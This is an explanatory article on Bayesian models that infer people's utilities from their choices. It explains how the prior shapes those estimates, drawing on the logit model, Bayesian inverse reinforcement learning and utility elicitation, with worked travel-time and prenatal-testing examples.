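# Bayesian models of human preferences and how the prior shapes the utilities they infer

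## Treating a person's utilities as unknown quantities

A Bayesian model of human preferences estimates what a person wants from their choices. It treats the person's utility function, a numerical scale on which more preferred outcomes score higher, as an unknown quantity. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the utility functions the person might have, and revises it with each choice the person makes. Economists use such models to value travel time, decision analysts use them to advise patients, and computer scientists use them to infer the goals behind an agent's behaviour. Researchers who train language models on people's comparisons have more recently adopted them too. The estimate always depends on both the choices and the prior, and it can depend mostly on the prior when the choices are few or uninformative.

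### What the numbers on a utility scale mean

Modern decision theorists usually treat utility as a measure of preference, which need not reflect pleasure or self-interest. If someone would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners, the donation has the higher utility for that person. Numerical utilities matter most in choices under risk, where a person picks an act without knowing how it will turn out. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Expected-utility theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility.

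Ranking the outcomes is not enough to make that recommendation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker most prefers to be dry with free hands, then to be dry with an umbrella, and least prefers to be wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the recommendation changes because the utilities are spaced differently. Being dry with an umbrella is halfway between the worst and best outcomes on the first scale, but only a third of the way up on the second.

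Expected-utility theory also depends only on the relative spacing of a person's utilities. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes no recommendation, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes no fact about the weather. The zero point and unit of a person's utility function are therefore arbitrary. This means a utility of 10 for Alice can't be compared with a utility of 10 for Bob, since no preference of either person relates the two scales.

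The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so analysts set them by convention. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes the standard gamble for medical decisions, in which the best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. The analyst offers the patient a choice between an intermediate outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The utility of the intermediate outcome is the *p* at which the patient has no preference between the two. A typical question concerns a pill that cures a disabling condition with probability *p* and otherwise kills painlessly. For the walker with the umbrella, the answer would be one half on the first scoring and one third on the second.

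### From utilities to choices

Most evidence about preferences comes from plainer choices than that, and to learn from them an analyst needs a rule that gives the probability of each choice for a person with given utilities. The strictest rule has everybody pick the best option every time. Under it, a single slip would rule out the person's true utility function for good, and people do slip. The softmax choice rule is more forgiving. A person who faces options with utilities $u_1, \dots, u_J$ picks option $i$ with probability

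$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\alpha u_i}}{e^{\alpha u_1}+\dots+e^{\alpha u_J}}$$

The choice sensitivity α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides *Multinomial logit* show that every option becomes equally likely as α falls towards zero, and that the person always takes the best one as α grows without limit. Doubling every utility and halving α leaves each choice probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot determine both α and the unit of utility, and the modeller has to fix one of them.

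Suppose a traveller can go by bus or by train, and the train costs 10 euros more but saves 30 minutes. The analyst measures utility in euros and sets the bus's utility to zero, which fixes the scale and zero point. The train's utility is then half of what the traveller would pay to save an hour, minus 10. Suppose this value of an hour is either 10 or 30 euros, and α is 0.2 per euro. At 10 euros an hour, the saved time is worth 5 euros, so the train's utility is −5 and the traveller takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{1})$, or 0.27. At 30 euros an hour, the train's utility is +5 and the probability is 0.73.

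These values are plausible. In *Values of Time, Reliability and Comfort in the Netherlands 2022*, Kouwenhoven, Muller and colleagues (2023) inferred the value of travel time from a survey in which more than 9,700 people chose between hypothetical trips that differed in time and cost. The average for motorised travel by land was about 10 euros an hour. Train commuters averaged 12 euros and business travellers about 21, so 30 euros an hour is high but possible.

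Economists call the softmax rule the logit model, and Train (2012), in *Logit*, traces how its interpretation developed. Luce derived the rule in 1959 by assuming only that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. Later authors, ending with Daniel McFadden in 1974, connected it to utility. They split each option's utility into a part the researcher can model and a part the researcher cannot see, and treated the unseen part as random. The logit formula results if, and only if, the unseen part follows a particular bell-like curve called the extreme value distribution.

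The randomness in this derivation need not be error. A traveller who values an hour at 30 euros and still takes the bus may have misread the timetable, or may have a friend on board. The formula uses the same parameter, α, to account for both. This hardly matters for predicting ticket sales, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to act on the traveller's behalf, because they should correct the misreading but respect the wish to ride with a friend.

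Researchers originally estimated utilities to predict choices. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden describes how his group used surveys and logit models to forecast demand for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's electric railway, before it opened. They predicted that it would carry 6.3 percent of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15 percent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden says they were partly right for the wrong reasons, because they overestimated both how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would keep using buses. An accurate total is therefore fairly weak evidence that the estimated utilities are correct.

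### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The softmax rule gives the probabilities of choices from utilities, but the analyst wants to infer utilities from choices. The likelihood of a utility function is the probability of the observed choices if that function were the true one. After the traveller takes the train once, the likelihood is 0.73 for a value of 30 euros an hour and 0.27 for a value of 10. The probability that the traveller values an hour at 30 euros depends both on these likelihoods and on how common such travellers are.

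If fifty of a hundred travellers value an hour at 30 euros, about 37 of them take the train, along with about 13 of the other fifty, so 73 percent of the people on the train are of the 30-euro kind. If only ten of the hundred are of that kind, about seven of them take the train, along with about 24 of the other ninety, and the share on the train is only 23 percent. The choice and the rule for interpreting it are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the starting mix.

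Bayes' theorem puts this into a formula. If $P(u)$ is the prior probability of a utility function $u$, and $P(c\mid u)$ is the likelihood of $u$ given the choices $c$, then the posterior, the probability of $u$ once the choices are in, is

$$P(u\mid c)=\frac{P(c\mid u)\,P(u)}{\sum_{u'}P(c\mid u')\,P(u')}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the posterior is proportional to prior times likelihood. With several choices, the analyst multiplies their likelihoods together. Here is how the probability of the 30-euro value moves under four priors:

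| Prior probability of 30 euros an hour | After one train choice | After five train choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each train choice multiplies the odds in favour of 30 euros by the same factor, 0.73 divided by 0.27, or about 2.7. An analyst with a prior of 0.1 starts at odds of one to nine and needs a little over two train choices to reach even odds, where an analyst with a prior of 0.5 starts. Enough train choices will overcome any low prior except the zero in the last row. Multiplying odds of zero by any factor leaves them at zero, so an analyst who gives a utility function no prior probability will never come to believe in it.

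The even prior also makes an assumption about the traveller. It implies an average value of 20 euros an hour, which is close to what Kouwenhoven and colleagues found for business trips. The prior of 0.1 implies an average of 12 euros, which is what they found for people commuting by train. An analyst watching a stranger on a platform could reasonably hold either prior, depending on whether the stranger seems to be commuting or travelling on business. After one ticket, the two analysts' probabilities still differ by a factor of three.

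The speed of learning also depends on α. With α at 1 per euro, one train choice moves the even prior to 0.993, as far as five choices do with α at 0.2. With α at 0.02, one choice moves it only to 0.525. An analyst who sets α too high, overrating the traveller's reliability, will therefore become confident too quickly. Multiplying the likelihoods can cause the same problem, because it is valid only if the choices are independent given the traveller's value of time. If the traveller takes the train five times out of habit, those trips may be closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

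### Utility as a random variable

Decision theorists have long assigned probabilities to events such as the weather while treating the decision maker's utilities as known. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) argued that a person's utility for an outcome should be a random variable like any other feature of the problem, with a probability density over its possible values. An adviser seldom knows the whole utility function of the person who wants advice, and the traditional theory cannot represent partial knowledge of it, whether that knowledge comes from experience with other people or from the person's answers to a few questions.

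Their main case was prenatal testing, where a woman must weigh the risk that a test will cause a miscarriage against what it could tell her about Down's syndrome. Five features describe an outcome: the test, the condition of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knows, and whether she can have a later pregnancy. These make 108 combinations, which Chajewska and colleagues reduced to 66 by simplifying the list and removing the very unlikely ones. Interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, so a complete interview would take more than six hours, and practitioners told the researchers that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions. Clinicians often avoided the problem by assuming one utility function for all patients, which, according to Chajewska and colleagues, had led to testing being recommended for every woman over 35.

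A probability distribution over utilities lets an adviser avoid both interviewing each patient at length and assuming that all patients have the same utilities. The adviser begins with the spread of utilities among similar people, asks the new patient a few questions, and updates the distribution. How an answer changes the distribution depends on the likelihood, for which the softmax rule is only one option. Chajewska and Koller treated each stated utility as the true one plus random noise, which moves an individual's estimate partway towards the rest of the population. Chajewska and colleagues treated an answer to a standard gamble as a strict constraint: if the patient prefers the sure outcome at *p* = 0.7, every utility for that outcome below 0.7 is ruled out. This is equivalent to a softmax rule with unlimited α. It keeps the computation simple, but it fits poorly with their own remark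 that people err most near the point of indifference, because one wrong answer there would permanently rule out the patient's true utility.

When a patient's utilities are called random, the distribution can simply describe what the adviser does not know, and the patient's wishes need not fluctuate. In an older version of the idea, the person choosing is the uncertain one. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, credits this version to Cyert and DeGroot and illustrates it with a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana. She learns about her own utilities by trying things, and may sensibly pick an option for what she will learn from it. The mathematics is much the same in both versions, but the evidence differs, because an adviser learns from the shopper's choice of a banana while the shopper learns from its taste.

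A harder objection is that a person may have no single utility for an outcome to be uncertain about. The prenatal data that Chajewska and Koller used came from 51 women who had valued 22 outcomes in two ways, by the standard gamble and by marking a position on a visual scale. These methods are known to yield very different utilities, and Chajewska and Koller kept the answers in separate databases. McFadden, looking back on three decades of choice modelling, likewise acknowledged that context can affect people's perceptions and, through them, their choices. Posteriors based on the two methods can each narrow steadily and still settle on different values.

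### When one choice leads to the next

Buying a ticket can be understood on its own, but many other choices make sense only as steps in a plan. Computer scientists call these sequential decision problems. At each step, the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A reward function represents utility by assigning a number to each state or step, and the agent tries to accumulate as much reward as possible. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward two steps away is multiplied by γ².

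What the agent should compare, then, is the long-run value of each action, written Q. It is the reward now plus the discounted rewards to be expected afterwards, and Q* is its value when the agent acts in the best possible way from the next step on. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring the reward function from behaviour. Early algorithms returned a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that behaviour usually contains too little information for that. In their illustration, an agent keeps returning to a state from which its best action can lead to any of three places, and a high reward at any one of the three would explain what it does. They proposed a distribution over reward functions instead, with the softmax rule applied to Q*. An agent with reward function $R$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

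$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b,R)}}$$

where the sum runs over the actions available in that state. Multiplying these probabilities over all observed steps gives the likelihood of $R$, and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior, up to a constant. It is the calculation from the train and the bus with Q* in place of utility. The two lines of work appear to have arrived at it separately: Ramachandran and Amir cite neither Chajewska and Koller nor the logit literature, though they do mention a connection to preference elicitation in economics.

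To see what Q* adds, suppose the traveller can buy a 60-euro railcard that makes the train as cheap as the bus from that day on, with one trip a day and γ at 0.9. On the day of purchase, the card costs more than it saves at either value of time. At 30 euros an hour, however, it saves time worth 15 euros a day, or 150 euros in total after discounting, so buying has a Q* of 90. Waiting has a Q* of 86, with 5 from today's full-price train trip and 81 from buying tomorrow. At 10 euros an hour, the saved time is worth only 50 euros in total, so buying has a Q* of −10, against 0 for staying with the bus. With α still at 0.2, the traveller buys with probability 0.69 at 30 euros an hour and 0.12 at 10. Seeing one purchase therefore raises the probability of the higher value of time from an even prior to 0.85. An analyst who counted only that day's rewards would give the purchase less than one chance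 in 20,000 at either value of time, and seeing it would raise the probability only to 0.73, the same as seeing the traveller buy a train ticket.

The denominator in the formula depends on the reward function because every Q* in it does. Ramachandran and Amir, however, write it as a constant and leave it out when they compare reward functions. Adding 1 to the reward in every state raises every Q* by 1/(1−γ), which increases the numerator without changing any choice. Without the denominator, the observed behaviour would therefore seem to favour the inflated rewards.

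Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the agent is already trying to maximise its reward, without exploring, and that its policy does not change with experience. These assumptions let them multiply the probabilities of separate steps. They suit an expert demonstrating a familiar task. A traveller who takes the train once to find out what it is like violates both, and an analyst using the formula would count that trip as evidence that the traveller places a high value on time.

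## The forms a prior over utilities can take

In the train and bus example, the prior was a single number, the probability that the traveller values an hour at 30 euros rather than 10. Real values of time can fall anywhere in a range, and a sequential problem has an unknown reward for every state, so an analyst usually needs a probability density over many numbers at once. Most analysts pick one from a few standard families. Each family implies an assumption about people that is not always easy to see in the formula.

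### One reward at a time

Ramachandran and Amir start from the simplest construction, in which the reward of each state is an independent draw from the same density. The prior for a whole reward function is then the product of these densities. They justify this by the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the distribution that adds least to what the analyst already knows. For a single reward *r* they propose four densities:

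| Prior | Density | Assumption about rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $\frac{1}{2R_{\max}}$ for $-R_{\max}\le r\le R_{\max}$ | All values within the limits are equally plausible |
| Gaussian | $\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$ | Most are near zero, and very large ones hardly ever occur |
| Laplace | $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-\lvert r\rvert/b}$ | Most are near zero, but a few may be large |
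| Beta | $\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{r(R_{\max}-r)}}$ for $0<r<R_{\max}$ | Most are close to the minimum or the maximum |

The constants in the table make each density integrate to one. The paper's constants for the Laplace and Beta priors do not, but this does not affect the posterior because the constants cancel.

Ramachandran and Amir recommend the uniform prior when the analyst knows only the limits of the rewards. For an analyst who does not want to set limits, they suggest giving every reward function the same density. This prior is "improper" because it integrates to infinity. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no choice, so no behaviour is evidence against very large rewards, and the posterior also integrates to infinity.

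Ramachandran and Amir suggest Gaussian and Laplace priors for problems in which most states have negligible rewards. The two priors differ in how they spread reward over states. Suppose a single reward of 1.5 and a pair of rewards of 1 would explain an agent's behaviour equally well, with all other rewards at zero. If the scale parameters σ and *b* are both 1, the Laplace prior gives the single reward 1.6 times the density of the pair, while the Gaussian prior gives the pair 1.1 times the density of the single reward. An analyst who chooses a Laplace prior over a Gaussian one therefore expects people to care about a few things rather than a little about many.

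The Beta prior is meant for planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and most others have low ones. But with both parameters set to one half, it is symmetric and makes a high reward as likely as a low one. An analyst who used it for a maze would expect half the squares to be worth reaching. A Beta prior with parameters of 0.1 and 0.9 would fit better, because its density still peaks at both ends but its average reward is only a tenth of the maximum.

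### The choices a prior implies

A uniform prior is uniform only on the scale the analyst chose, so two analysts who both mean to assume nothing can start from different beliefs. Suppose they know only that a traveller values an hour of saved travel time at between 5 and 50 euros. The first analyst puts a uniform prior on that value, which gives a 44 percent chance that it is above 30 euros. The second puts a uniform prior on the number of extra minutes the traveller would accept to save one euro, which is between 1.2 and 12. This prior gives only a 7 percent chance that an hour is worth more than 30 euros.

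The same thing happens between utilities and choices. Suppose two options differ by one unit of some attribute, such as comfort, and a person's utility for each unit is a weight *w*. With α at 1, the softmax rule gives the better-equipped option a probability of $1/(1+e^{-w})$. This passes 95 percent when *w* is above the natural logarithm of 19, or 2.94, and falls below 5 percent when *w* is under −2.94. An analyst who wants to be open-minded about *w* might give it a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a large standard deviation. Here is what several standard deviations imply about the person's choices:

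| Standard deviation of *w* | Chance that the person picks the same option more than 95% of the time | Chance that the person picks each option at least 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 73% |
| 1.8 | 10% | 46% |
| 3 | 33% | 29% |
| 10 | 77% | 9% |

The wide prior is vague about the weight, but it implies that nearly everyone either almost always chooses the more comfortable option or almost never does. It also leads an analyst to draw strong conclusions from very little evidence. After seeing the person choose the more comfortable option once, an analyst with this prior expects the same choice next time with a probability of 0.92, compared with 0.59 under a prior with a standard deviation of 1.

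A standard deviation of about 1.8 comes closest to treating all choice probabilities as equally likely. If the probability of choosing an option is uniform between 0 and 1, then *w* follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and has a standard deviation of 1.81. That figure applies only to options that differ by one unit of one attribute. If they differ by one unit on each of ten attributes, and each weight has an independent normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the difference in utility has a standard deviation of 3.2. The chance of a near-certain choice is then 35 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for options that differ by one unit of one attribute under the same prior.

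The effect is stronger in sequential problems. For example, an agent with α still at 1 might choose between two rooms whose rewards are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. If the chosen room gives its reward once, immediately, the utilities differ by at most 2, so the agent picks the better room with probability at most 0.88. If the agent instead stays in the room and collects its reward at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, the difference in long-run value is ten times larger. The same prior then gives a 73 percent chance that the agent picks one room more than 95 percent of the time.

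An analyst can find such surprises in advance by drawing utility functions from the prior, simulating the choices they imply, and checking whether anyone would choose that way. A simulated commuter's choices are usually easier to judge than the prior's standard deviation.

### Priors that link outcomes

Independent priors also ignore the common assumption that similar outcomes have similar utilities. In an adventure game, the value of opening the treasure chest should hardly depend on whether some door behind the player is locked. Under an independent prior, however, the states "chest open, door locked" and "chest open, door unlocked" have unrelated rewards, so the analyst has to learn each one separately.

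Ramachandran and Amir dealt with this case by borrowing the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose neighbouring atoms tend to line up. They described each game state by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the player has the key, and treated neighbouring states as likely to have correlated rewards. The prior is

$$P(R)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-J\sum_{(s,s')}R(s)R(s')-H\sum_s R(s)\Big)$$

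where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and *Z* is a constant. *J* controls how strongly neighbours resemble each other, and *H* pushes all rewards up or down. With the signs as printed, *J* has to be negative for neighbours to be alike. At *J* = −0.5 and *H* = 0, two neighbours with rewards of 1 and 1 have 2.7 times the density of two with rewards of 1 and −1.

To test the prior, the researchers generated adventure games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. The player looked for treasure and avoided obstacles such as guards and traps. The researchers then inferred the rewards from behaviour under the Ising prior, a Gaussian prior and a uniform prior, and plotted the error in the inferred rewards for games of 10 to 1,000 states. They report significantly lower error with the Ising prior than with the other two. This is good evidence that a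 prior helps when it matches the structure of the problem, but weaker evidence for the Ising prior itself, because the researchers chose it expecting rewards in these games to be correlated. They also do not report how they set *J* and *H* or how many games they used.

Chajewska and Koller linked outcomes differently, by writing utility as a sum of subutility functions, each of which depends on only a few attributes. A person's utility for a holiday, for example, might be the sum of one function of its cost, one of the weather and one of the accommodation. The same attribute may appear in more than one function. In their prenatal testing problem, nine numbers would determine all 108 utilities if every attribute contributed separately. But a woman's feelings about losing a pregnancy may depend on whether she can have another, in which case those two attributes belong in the same function.

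Their prior assumes that the population contains several types of people. Each type *t* has its own way of dividing up the utility function, and the weights $w_t$ that fill in the subutility functions follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. This makes the prior a mixture of Gaussians, and it can have several peaks, as one would expect if some women dread a miscarriage most and others a missed diagnosis. If $A_t$ is the matrix that turns weights into utilities, $u$ the list of utilities a woman states, and $\sigma_t$ the standard deviation of the noise in her answers, then the most probable weights for a woman of type *t* minimise

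$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\lVert A_t w_t-u\rVert^2+\frac12 (w_t-\mu_t)^{\top}\Sigma_t^{-1}(w_t-\mu_t)$$

The first term penalises disagreement with her answers, and the second penalises distance from the average for her type. Suppose an outcome's utility averages 0.8 in her type, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and she states 0.5. If the noise in her answers also has a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate is 0.65. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate is 0.74. Chajewska and Koller found that, on artificial data, such estimates had smaller errors than estimates based on the answers alone.

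Their program learned the types and the decompositions from the data. It started with a candidate structure and tried small changes: adding an attribute to a subutility function, removing one, or creating a new function with a single attribute. After each change, it refitted the Gaussians and scored the structure by the approximate probability it gave the data. It kept changes that improved the score, and restarted from random structures to avoid getting stuck. The prior over the Gaussians' parameters was a Normal-Wishart distribution. The closely related inverse Wishart causes trouble in choice surveys.

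For the prenatal data, the best-scoring models had three types of women with different decompositions, and they linked pregnancy loss with Down's syndrome and with future pregnancy. Those links are plausible, but tests on artificial data give reason to doubt the details. When Chajewska and Koller generated data for 10 to 100 people of two types, the program always found one type with fully separate attributes and one with no separation, regardless of the true structure. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to come within one attribute of the right structure. The prenatal database had 51 women, and Chajewska and Koller warn against reading the models as the true structure of the population.

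Sums of subutility functions still require a list of attributes with a few values each. Gaussian processes can handle continuous features and rewards that depend on them in complicated ways. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, under which the function's values at any set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used one as a prior over reward functions. For two states with feature lists $x_i$ and $x_j$, the covariance of the rewards is

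$$k(x_i,x_j)=\beta\exp\Big(-\tfrac12 (x_i-x_j)^{\top}\Lambda(x_i-x_j)\Big)$$

where β sets the overall size of the rewards and Λ is a diagonal matrix with a relevance weight for each feature. If two states differ by three units of a feature with a weight of 1, their rewards have a correlation of 0.01. If the weight is 0.01, the correlation is 0.96, so the feature barely matters. The prior therefore assumes that similar situations are about equally good, and the relevance weights define what counts as similar. Levine and colleagues estimated these weights from the behaviour too, with a further penalty that pushes them towards zero, because they expected only a few features to matter. A smooth function is a poor description of a reward that jumps at a threshold, so they also devised a version that allows rapid change in one region of a feature and little elsewhere.

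In one test by Levine and colleagues, the driver on a simulated motorway went as fast as possible but never drove at more than twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle. No weighted sum of speed and distance to police can express this rule, because speeding is good far from police and bad near them. On the training roads, with discrete features, the Gaussian process did only a little better than earlier methods. On new roads it did much better, which suggests that the earlier methods had found rewards that fitted the training roads without capturing the rule. The methods it beat included a linear one with a Laplace prior. Levine and colleagues note that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and they would expect linear methods and the Gaussian process to perform similarly when the right features are already known.

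### Priors over how people choose

So far the prior has covered only what people want, with α fixed. An analyst is seldom sure how reliably someone pursues their goals either. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed a joint prior over the reward function *R* and the policy π:

$$P(R,\pi)=P(R)\,P(\pi\mid R)$$

Under the softmax rule, the reward function and α together determine the policy, so the second factor becomes a prior over α. Their experiments used a uniform prior between 0 and 1 for each reward parameter and the density $e^{-\alpha}$ for α. That density puts 63 percent of its probability on values of α below 1 and 5 percent on values above 3. When α is 1, a person choosing once between rewards of 0 and 1 has a 73 percent chance of taking the better one, so this prior makes rather careless behavior likely in simple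 choices. The same values of α imply more consistent behavior in long problems, because differences in long-run value can be much larger.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tried this on randomly generated environments and mazes. Policies based on the rewards they inferred from an imperfect demonstrator did better than the demonstrator, as measured by the demonstrator's own rewards. Ramachandran and Amir's method did worse, which Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis attributed to its "very restrictive prior". This explanation is a guess, since they did not vary the prior alone. They also drew the true rewards from the same Beta family as their own prior, which helped their method somewhat.

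A joint prior still has to fix the unit of reward, because choices cannot separate it from α. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011), a companion paper on populations of agents, fixes the unit with a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards are never negative and always add up to one. α then measures only how reliable the person is. However, the average reward shrinks as the analyst adds states, from 0.1 in a problem with 10 states to 0.01 in one with 100, so a prior over α that suits one problem may not suit the other.

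They also found the softmax rule awkward and hard to justify, and proposed a prior over how close to optimal the person is. The analyst first infers a distribution over policies from the behaviour, without referring to rewards. For each policy, the analyst then finds the reward functions under which it loses less than some amount ε compared with the best policy, spreads probability over them, and averages over ε using a prior such as the exponential. If money is the unit and the exponential has a mean of 10 euros, there is a 63 percent chance that the person's policy costs them less than 10 euros. A decision analyst may well find it easier to put a number on this loss than on α. The method still needs a prior over rewards, because a reward function that is the same in every state makes every policy optimal and so passes the test for any ε. The analyst has to decide how much probability to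 give such functions.

Sometimes a prior has to supply a preference that the behaviour cannot reveal. A commuter who knows the timetable never looks at the departure board, so a newcomer who copies her won't either. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) deals with experts who never demonstrate how to gather information because they can already see things that the learner cannot. The method combines the demonstrations with a prior that specifies the penalty for exploring, which gives a posterior over rewards. It then finds the best policy for a learner who has to explore.

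### Priors in methods that state none

A prior can also enter a model by accident, as it did when Ramachandran and Amir left out the softmax denominator. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the resulting formula ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. The omission amounts to a change of prior, because

$$e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}=P(a\mid s,R)\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b,R)}$$

Using the left-hand side as the likelihood gives the same posterior as using the correct softmax probability and multiplying the prior by the sum on the right once for every observed step. When α is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, raising every reward by 1 multiplies that sum by about 22,000. A uniform prior therefore acts like one that strongly favours high rewards.

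Other methods contain a prior because they need some way to choose among many reward functions that fit. The first algorithms for the problem came from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. When the whole policy is known and optimal, they could describe exactly which reward functions make it optimal, but these always include the function that is zero everywhere. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, they picked one by looking for a large gap between the expert's action and the next best, and for small rewards. In symbols, they maximised

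$$\sum_s\Big[Q(s,\pi(s))-\max_{a\neq\pi(s)}Q(s,a)\Big]-\lambda\sum_s\lvert R(s)\rvert$$

According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the rewards are bounded because the gap could otherwise grow without limit, and the term with λ is there to make most rewards zero.

Ng and Russell's penalty on the absolute rewards is equivalent to a Laplace prior. The logarithm of the Laplace density is $-\lvert r\rvert/b$ plus a constant, so subtracting λ times the sum of the absolute rewards is the same as adding the logarithm of a Laplace prior with *b* = 1/λ. Ramachandran and Amir state a theorem, without proof, that if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate, the reward function with the highest posterior density, under a Laplace prior. The penalty matches the prior exactly, but the rest of Ng and Russell's objective, which favors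 a large gap in value between the best two actions, has a different form from the likelihood in Ramachandran and Amir's model.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to most of the algorithms then in use. They allowed the likelihood to be proportional to $e^{\beta f}$, where *f* is any measure of how well a reward function fits the behaviour and β scales it. They then showed that five algorithms return MAP estimates:

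| Algorithm | Measure of fit | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled behaviour | How far the expert falls short of the best policy | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss term | The same shortfall, or its square | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The smallest lead of the new policy over the expert on any feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Squared differences between predicted and observed actions | Uniform |
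| Maximum entropy | Probability of the observed paths | Uniform |

Ng and Russell's paper contains two priors, a Laplace prior for a fully known policy and a uniform prior for a sample of behaviour. A user who switched algorithms to suit the data would change the prior without noticing. The theorem is not very surprising, since Choi and Kim's definition lets almost any score count as a likelihood, but it is useful because it makes the priors explicit. Four of the five priors are uniform over the feature weights, so they depend on the units used to measure the features.

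Choi and Kim also measured how much a better prior helps. They built grid worlds divided into regions, drew a weight for each region from a Gaussian distribution, and gave the algorithms ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. On a 24-by-24 grid with 144 regions, the MAP estimate under a uniform prior had an error of 8.46 in the weights. With the true Gaussian prior and the same likelihood, the error was 1.30. The policies improved much less, with the value lost by following the inferred rewards falling from 0.57 to 0.45. With 36 regions, the true prior reduced the error in the weights from 4.45 to 0.83 but slightly increased the lost value, from 0.13 to 0.16.

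Much of the improvement in the weights probably came from pulling the estimates towards zero, where most of the true weights were. Choi and Kim's results for maximum margin planning, which has a Gaussian prior built in, show that similarly accurate weights can still produce a much worse policy. With 36 regions, its weights were almost as accurate, with an error of 0.85, but its policy lost 10.74 in value, about eighty times as much as the policy from the uniform prior.

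## What choices leave open and the prior decides

Choi and Kim's results under a uniform prior suggest that many different feature weights can lead to almost the same behaviour, in which case demonstrations give little help in choosing among them. In some problems, enough choices make any reasonable prior irrelevant, but in others the prior still determines part of the answer however many choices the analyst sees.

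### When the prior stops mattering

Suppose two analysts watch a traveller who values an hour at 20 euros, and both know that α is 0.2. Both have normal priors over the value of an hour with a standard deviation of 5 euros, but one expects a commuter and sets the mean at 12 euros, while the other expects a business traveller and sets it at 20. The traveller chooses repeatedly from the original menu, in which the train costs 10 euros more than the bus and saves 30 minutes. The analysts' estimates differ by about 4.9 euros after 10 choices, 1.1 euros after 100 and 13 cents after 1,000. The gap shrinks because each choice adds a term to the log-likelihood, while the log prior stays the same.

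Bochkina (2022) reviews the general result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*. With many independent observations, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred close to the true value. Its width depends on the model and the amount of data, and the prior's influence disappears.

The theorem requires the model to be correct, so that some value of the parameters gives the real probabilities of the choices, and only one value may do so. The prior density must be continuous near that value and positive there. *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019) states the second requirement on the prior as putting some probability on every neighbourhood of the truth.

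Older versions of the theorem also require the likelihood to be smooth. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) drops that requirement but needs the logarithms of both the likelihood and the prior to be concave, meaning that they never curve upwards. The softmax likelihood qualifies when α is fixed and utility is a weighted sum of attributes. Uniform, Gaussian and Laplace priors also qualify, but Ramachandran and Amir's U-shaped Beta prior does not, so an analyst who uses it has to rely on the older versions.

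### Undetermined directions

Both analysts knew α. If they don't, the same menu leaves them stuck. A traveller with an α of 0.2 who values an hour at 30 euros takes the train with probability 0.73. A traveller with an α of 0.1 who values it at 40 euros gets twice as much utility from the train and is half as sensitive to it, so the probability is again 0.73. The same is true at 60 euros with an α of 0.05, and at 22 euros with an α of 1. If $v$ is the value of an hour, the choice probability depends only on

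$$\varphi=\alpha\left(\frac{v}{2}-10\right)$$

and φ is 1 in all four cases. Measuring utility in euros fixes its unit, but it does not help here, because the price difference never varies and the analyst never sees how strongly the traveller responds to one more euro.

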